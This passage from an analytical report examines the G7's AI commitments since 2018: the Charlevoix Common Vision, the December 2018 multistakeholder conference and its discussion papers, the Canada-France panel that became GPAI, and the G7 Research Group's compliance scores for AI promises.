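The risks the leaders included were familiar at the time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described four fears prominent in research and news coverage: that AI would threaten jobs, that malevolent people would misuse it, that it would escape accountability and that it would spread bias. The leaders touched on all four. They wrote nothing about AI in weapons, people losing control of AI systems, surveillance or the concentration of AI in a few companies. Guidance on human intervention comes closest to the problem of control, but it concerns when a person should step into a decision and assumes that the person can. The leaders addressed election interference in a separate declaration, in which they planned to talk to social media platforms about foreign misuse of information technology.

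Jobin and colleagues included the Common Vision among 84 sets of principles and guidelines for ethical AI, listing its issuer as "Leaders of the G7". On their map of where the documents came from, they marked the G7 countries as having endorsed it. They sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven principles, each with a list of related words. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Their table gives only totals for the whole set, but the Common Vision can be checked against their word lists. It has words for all five of these principles and for beneficence, trust, and freedom and autonomy, but none for sustainability, dignity or solidarity.

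A match of this kind shows only that the leaders used the vocabulary of AI ethics. The Common Vision qualifies under freedom and autonomy because the list for that principle includes "empowerment", which the leaders used for women's economic position and for help to elderly and disabled people. Jobin and colleagues found that documents sharing a principle often differed on what it meant and how to put it into practice. Most of the Common Vision is about what governments will promote or fund, and it gives developers very little guidance on how to build a system.

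### Kananaskis in 2025 and Évian in 2026

AI almost disappeared from the leaders' commitments for four years after Charlevoix. Kirton counted two AI commitments from 2019 to 2022, then six in 2023 and 25 in 2024. Canada next held the presidency in 2025, and at Kananaskis in June the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, nearly three times as long as the Common Vision. Kirton gave its number of commitments as 47 in one sentence and 49 in another, and the appendix lists 48. Only eight recognised any risk, which Kirton put at 17 per cent, consistent with a total of 47.

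The fall from 88 to 17 per cent exaggerates the change, because Kirton seems to have used a stricter test for the later text. A commitment at Kananaskis to encourage girls and members of "communities left behind by globalization" to study science and technology counts under gender but not under risk. At least some of the very similar commitments from 2018 must have counted as risk, or the risk total could not have reached 21. On the narrower count of eleven out of 23, the share still fell sharply, from about 48 per cent to 17. Gender commitments fell further, from eight to one.

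The G7 (2025) leaders kept the phrase "human-centric" in their opening sentence but added a goal absent from the Common Vision, that AI should promote "our national security". Most of their commitments were about getting governments and small businesses to use AI. These were often more concrete than anything from Charlevoix, where the leaders had given nobody a task with a deadline. The 2025 leaders promised a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI and a network of government experts, and they told their ministers to deliver a plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers produced the plan at their meeting in Toronto on 30 and 31 October.

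France hosted the next summit, at Évian in June 2026. The closing day included a session devoted to AI, and Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would attend. It is less clear whether the leaders adopted anything on AI. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026) reported that they published nine documents on separate themes, a format the organisers had chosen in advance to avoid highlighting differences between the United States and its allies. Xinhua listed geopolitics, the global economy and public health among the themes, but did not mention AI or give the full list.

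The G7's digital and technology ministers adopted a text on AI that year. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* (2026) dates it to 29 May, about two weeks before the summit. The ministers addressed it to governments, AI providers, researchers and civil society. It covered the opportunities of openness in AI and a shared language for discussing it.

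## The December conference and the record of the commitments

The December conference resulted from the innovation ministers' decision in March, not from the Common Vision, in which the leaders promised only to "facilitate multistakeholder dialogue" on AI.

### From the decision to the conference

Bains announced the conference date on 17 October. The Government of Canada's *Canada to host landmark G7 conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the conference as "an outcome" of the March meeting. It also mentions the joint statement that Canada and France had issued in June, but not the Common Vision. The event page of Bains's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also traces the conference to the ministers' statement. The organisers wanted to build on "a common vision of human-centric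 AI", but that phrase comes from the ministers' statement.

The ministers had asked for a conference in the fall, and it took place on 6 December, about two weeks before the season ended. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, the world's largest on machine learning, was held the same week. Canada was also to set up a working group for the ministers' conference, but neither the October announcement nor the event page mentions it.

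G7 partners selected the approximately 150 participants, who heard presentations from AI experts and joined breakout sessions on "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". That topic gave trust and responsibility more prominence than they had in the ministers' plan for the conference. But the Canadian government also had an economic purpose. Bains said in October that the conference would help to "explore business opportunities related to AI", and on the day of the conference Trudeau announced an investment in AI that was meant to create over 16,000 jobs.

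The guests included critics of regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher, was invited as a US expert. Two days before the conference, in Technology Liberation Front's *Debating the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that developers should generally be free to innovate without prior permission. He preferred "soft law", such as codes of conduct and best practices, and doubted that a new agency for AI or robotics would add much to the work of existing regulators of cars, drones and medical devices. According to ITIF's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, spoke on a panel. Two of 150 guests are too few to indicate much about the balance of opinion at the conference.

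### The discussion papers and the two texts

Experts from several G7 countries wrote papers to start the breakout discussions. The papers on accountability, inclusion and the future of work covered subjects from both G7 texts, and often went further than the ministers or leaders had. These papers did not commit any government, and each carries a disclaimer to that effect.

The accountability paper had Canadian and Japanese co-leads, who wrote it at the Canadian government's request. Millar, Barron and colleagues (2018), in *Accountability in AI*, found three meanings of "accountability" in the literature:

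- a property of the AI system itself, for example that it can explain its outputs;
- the responsibility of particular people or groups for what the system does;
- a property of the whole arrangement in which organisations develop, buy and use the system, for example that they have to assess its impact.

The ministers' wording on accountability is closest to the first meaning, and the leaders came closer to the second by adding liability. The ministers' call to consider the impacts on citizens early is the closest either text comes to the third.

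Millar and colleagues also questioned the assumption in both texts that more trust in AI is better. People can trust a system too much as well as too little. They cited accidents in which drivers believed that an automated car could do more than it could. They therefore recommended "appropriate" trust, which matches how reliably a system does its job. By that standard, the ministers' plan to raise awareness of AI's benefits could do harm if it led people to trust an unreliable system.

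The organisers of the accountability paper put an early draft online for public comment, and people in Canada and Japan disagreed about regulation. One commenter argued that codes of conduct would not be enough to prevent abuse and that legal responses would be necessary. Another argued that principles for AI should be non-regulatory to avoid hampering innovation at an early stage. The comments also included a request for close attention to situations in which people could lose control of AI systems, a risk that the leaders had left out of the Common Vision. One commenter wanted governments to consider whether trade secrets and copyright hinder accountability, as the G7's own clause on source code might.

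For the conference itself, Millar and colleagues proposed seven questions, including which AI systems need stricter accountability and whether regulation or some other mechanism suits each use. They also suggested things the G7 could do next:

- explore opening the planned Canada-France study group to other G7 members;
- endorse an existing declaration of principles on ethical AI, or write a new one;
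- form a working group to share best practices;
- hold a multistakeholder meeting regularly;
- support national initiatives on accountability.

Most of these would have been firmer than anything in the Common Vision, because an outsider could check whether the G7 had done them.

The inclusion paper, ISED's *AI for Society* (2018), corresponds to the ministers' third aim and to the leaders' fourth commitment, on involving women and underrepresented groups in AI. It also covers the risk that AI's benefits will be shared unequally, for example if only rich countries or hospitals have the latest tools for detecting disease early. The recommendations include better access to venture capital, data and training, a closer role for end users in design, and consideration of a broader social safety net for people whose jobs AI displaces. Neither G7 text goes as far as the safety net recommendation.

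Three Italian and two French researchers wrote the paper on the future of work, which corresponds to the leaders' commitments on lifelong learning and retraining. *Skills for the Modern Economy* (Metta, Maresca and colleagues, 2018) analyses work by task rather than by job. AI can make new tasks possible, take over tasks that people do now, or help people make decisions, and the effect on a worker depends on the mix. If AI handles a call centre's simple requests, for instance, the staff are left with the difficult ones, which may raise their skills but also wear them out.

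The two G7 texts deal with whether people can get new jobs and barely mention how AI might change the jobs they keep. Metta and colleagues warned of exhaustion, isolation and loss of autonomy at work, and insisted that workers should be able to question an AI system's recommendations. They wanted education for AI scientists, experts in the fields that use AI, teachers and the general public. They also suggested dividing qualifications into "skills blocks", so that a qualified worker could take one extra module without repeating a whole programme. They expected gradual change to be easiest to manage, but noted that a safe and affordable driverless truck could force many drivers to retrain quickly.

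ISED's event page lists an agenda and a final summary report, but no declaration or new commitment by governments. This is consistent with the modest promise the ministers had made and kept, which was to hold a conference to "further discuss" AI.

### The Canada-France panel

The main announcement at the conference concerned an international study group on AI, a project of Canada and France rather than the G7. The two governments had called for the group in their joint statement of 7 June 2018. It would include experts from government, science, industry and civil society, have a small permanent staff, and "work independently" to analyse the technology and the consequences of its use. A task force was to report by the end of the year on how to set it up, and the two governments would share the results within the G7.

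By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). McIntyre (2018) reported in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* that Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced the plans at the Montreal conference. A 2019 account that names Cédric O as the French minister present is mistaken, because O did not take over the post until March 2019.

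Under the proposed mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would analyse AI to guide policy and "responsible adoption", grounded in human rights. It would also monitor work elsewhere, look for gaps and bring international initiatives together. Its possible themes ranged from data and privacy to the future of work and the law. This work was broader and more continuous than a one-day conference could handle.

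The mandate was less clear about independence. In June the two governments had written that the group "must be able to work independently". In December they wrote that the panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members", without repeating the word "independently". They may still have intended the panel to be independent, but a panel that waits for its members to ask is less free to choose an awkward subject. They also left open which countries could join, who would pay and where the staff would work.

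In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft declaration for the panel, but the panel never started work under that name. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) took its place in June 2020, with all the G7 countries and the European Union among its 15 founding members. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, and in 2024 the OECD and GPAI combined their work on AI in an integrated partnership that kept the GPAI name.

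The G7 leaders gradually adopted the project as their own. At Biarritz in 2019 they promised to "continue to explore ways" to share "multidisciplinary research results on artificial intelligence issues and best practices", and to bring international AI initiatives together. The wording is very close to that of the panel's proposed mandate. At Cornwall in 2021 they said the Canadian and French presidencies had "advanced" GPAI in 2018 and 2019. This accurately describes what the two host governments did, but neither the Montreal statement nor the Common Vision had asked for such a body.

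### How the Toronto researchers keep score

The most systematic evidence on whether governments kept their promises comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which Kirton directs. After each summit, volunteers select some of the leaders' commitments and look for public evidence of what each member did. They do not normally score ministers' promises, so the December conference did not count toward the G7's score.

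Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the result into a percentage. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) uses a scale on which +1 is 100 per cent, 0 is 50 per cent and −1 is zero. The percentages therefore look generous. The G7 would score 50 if every member complied only partly, and a score of 75 does not mean that members did three quarters of what they had promised.

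The group chose 20 of the 315 Charlevoix commitments to assess. None of those in the *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou 2019) came from the Common Vision. The closest to its trade clause was a promise in the communiqué to enforce and develop trade rules, including on forced technology transfer. That promise scored 56 per cent in the first six months, with the United States and the United Kingdom each getting −1. Because the promise was much wider than the clause, the score is weak evidence about the clause.

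One of the 20 commitments is easy to confuse with the Common Vision but comes from the communiqué, in which the leaders resolved to ensure that "all workers" have the skills and education to prosper as new technologies change work. The *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) gave all eight members, including the European Union, the full score of +1.00 on this commitment.

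That perfect score came from a lenient test. A member complied fully if it acted on both skills and education, even without showing that its measures reached all workers. Canada's evidence included 2.8 million Canadian dollars for labour market information in the trucking industry and an agreement to give Alberta over 1.7 billion dollars for training and other support over six years. The governments announced the agreement on 27 June 2018, 18 days after the summit, so they had probably been negotiating it long before. The score shows that Canada acted consistently with its promise, but not that the promise changed what it did.

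The group later scored one commitment from the Common Vision itself, the part of commitment 8 in which the leaders promised to promote "workforce development and reskilling programs". Kirton reported compliance of 75 per cent, or +0.50 on the original scale, but gave no scores for individual members. If the group scored all eight members, at least half complied fully, since an average of +0.50 could mean four full and four partial scores, or six full scores and two failures.

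The commitment also does not mention AI, so a government could comply by retraining workers for any kind of new job, without spending anything on AI skills. The only score for the Common Vision therefore does not measure whether governments protected privacy, addressed bias or gave guidance on human intervention. The group seems not to have treated assessing the other commitments as urgent. According to a working note in Kirton's appendix, it assigned the neighbouring commitment, on labour market policies, to an analyst only in January 2025.

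### The 92 per cent average

Kirton wrote in December 2025 that G7 members had complied with their assessed AI commitments at an average of 92 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for all subjects since the summits began. He concluded that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". The 92 per cent average covers four of the 32 AI commitments he counted from 2018 to 2023.

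| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "Continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI and share research | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | "Aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Tell ministers to set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |

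Three of the four commitments were mostly promises to talk, explore or persuade, so it is not surprising that governments kept them. Setting up the Hiroshima process was at least a definite task with a deadline, but a perfect score for starting discussions does not show what they achieved. The Charlevoix commitment, the only one about programmes for the public, scored lowest.

Adding two newer scores would lower the average only slightly, to about 91 per cent. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored two AI commitments from the 2025 summit, on adoption by small businesses and on energy supply chains, at 88 per cent each. Kirton also left out a 2024 promise to make AI foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work, although the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) had assessed it six months earlier. The small number of assessments and the ease of some promises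 matter more than any single missing score.

The same group has published a much lower compliance figure for a wider set of subjects. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* combines AI with quantum technology and older digital issues such as internet access. Scott found average compliance of 74 per cent with the 22 commitments the group had assessed in this area, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects. The United Kingdom led with 90 per cent, the United States had 76 and Italy came last with 51.

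In June 2026 the G7 Research Group put members' compliance with their AI and quantum commitments at 74 per cent, and that of the United States at 76. Both numbers match Scott's, so they probably cover the same wider set of commitments. The group also put compliance with the 2025 commitments on AI, quantum and digital issues at 91 per cent. That matches the average of the six digital scores from the 2025 summit, only two of which were for commitments specifically on AI.
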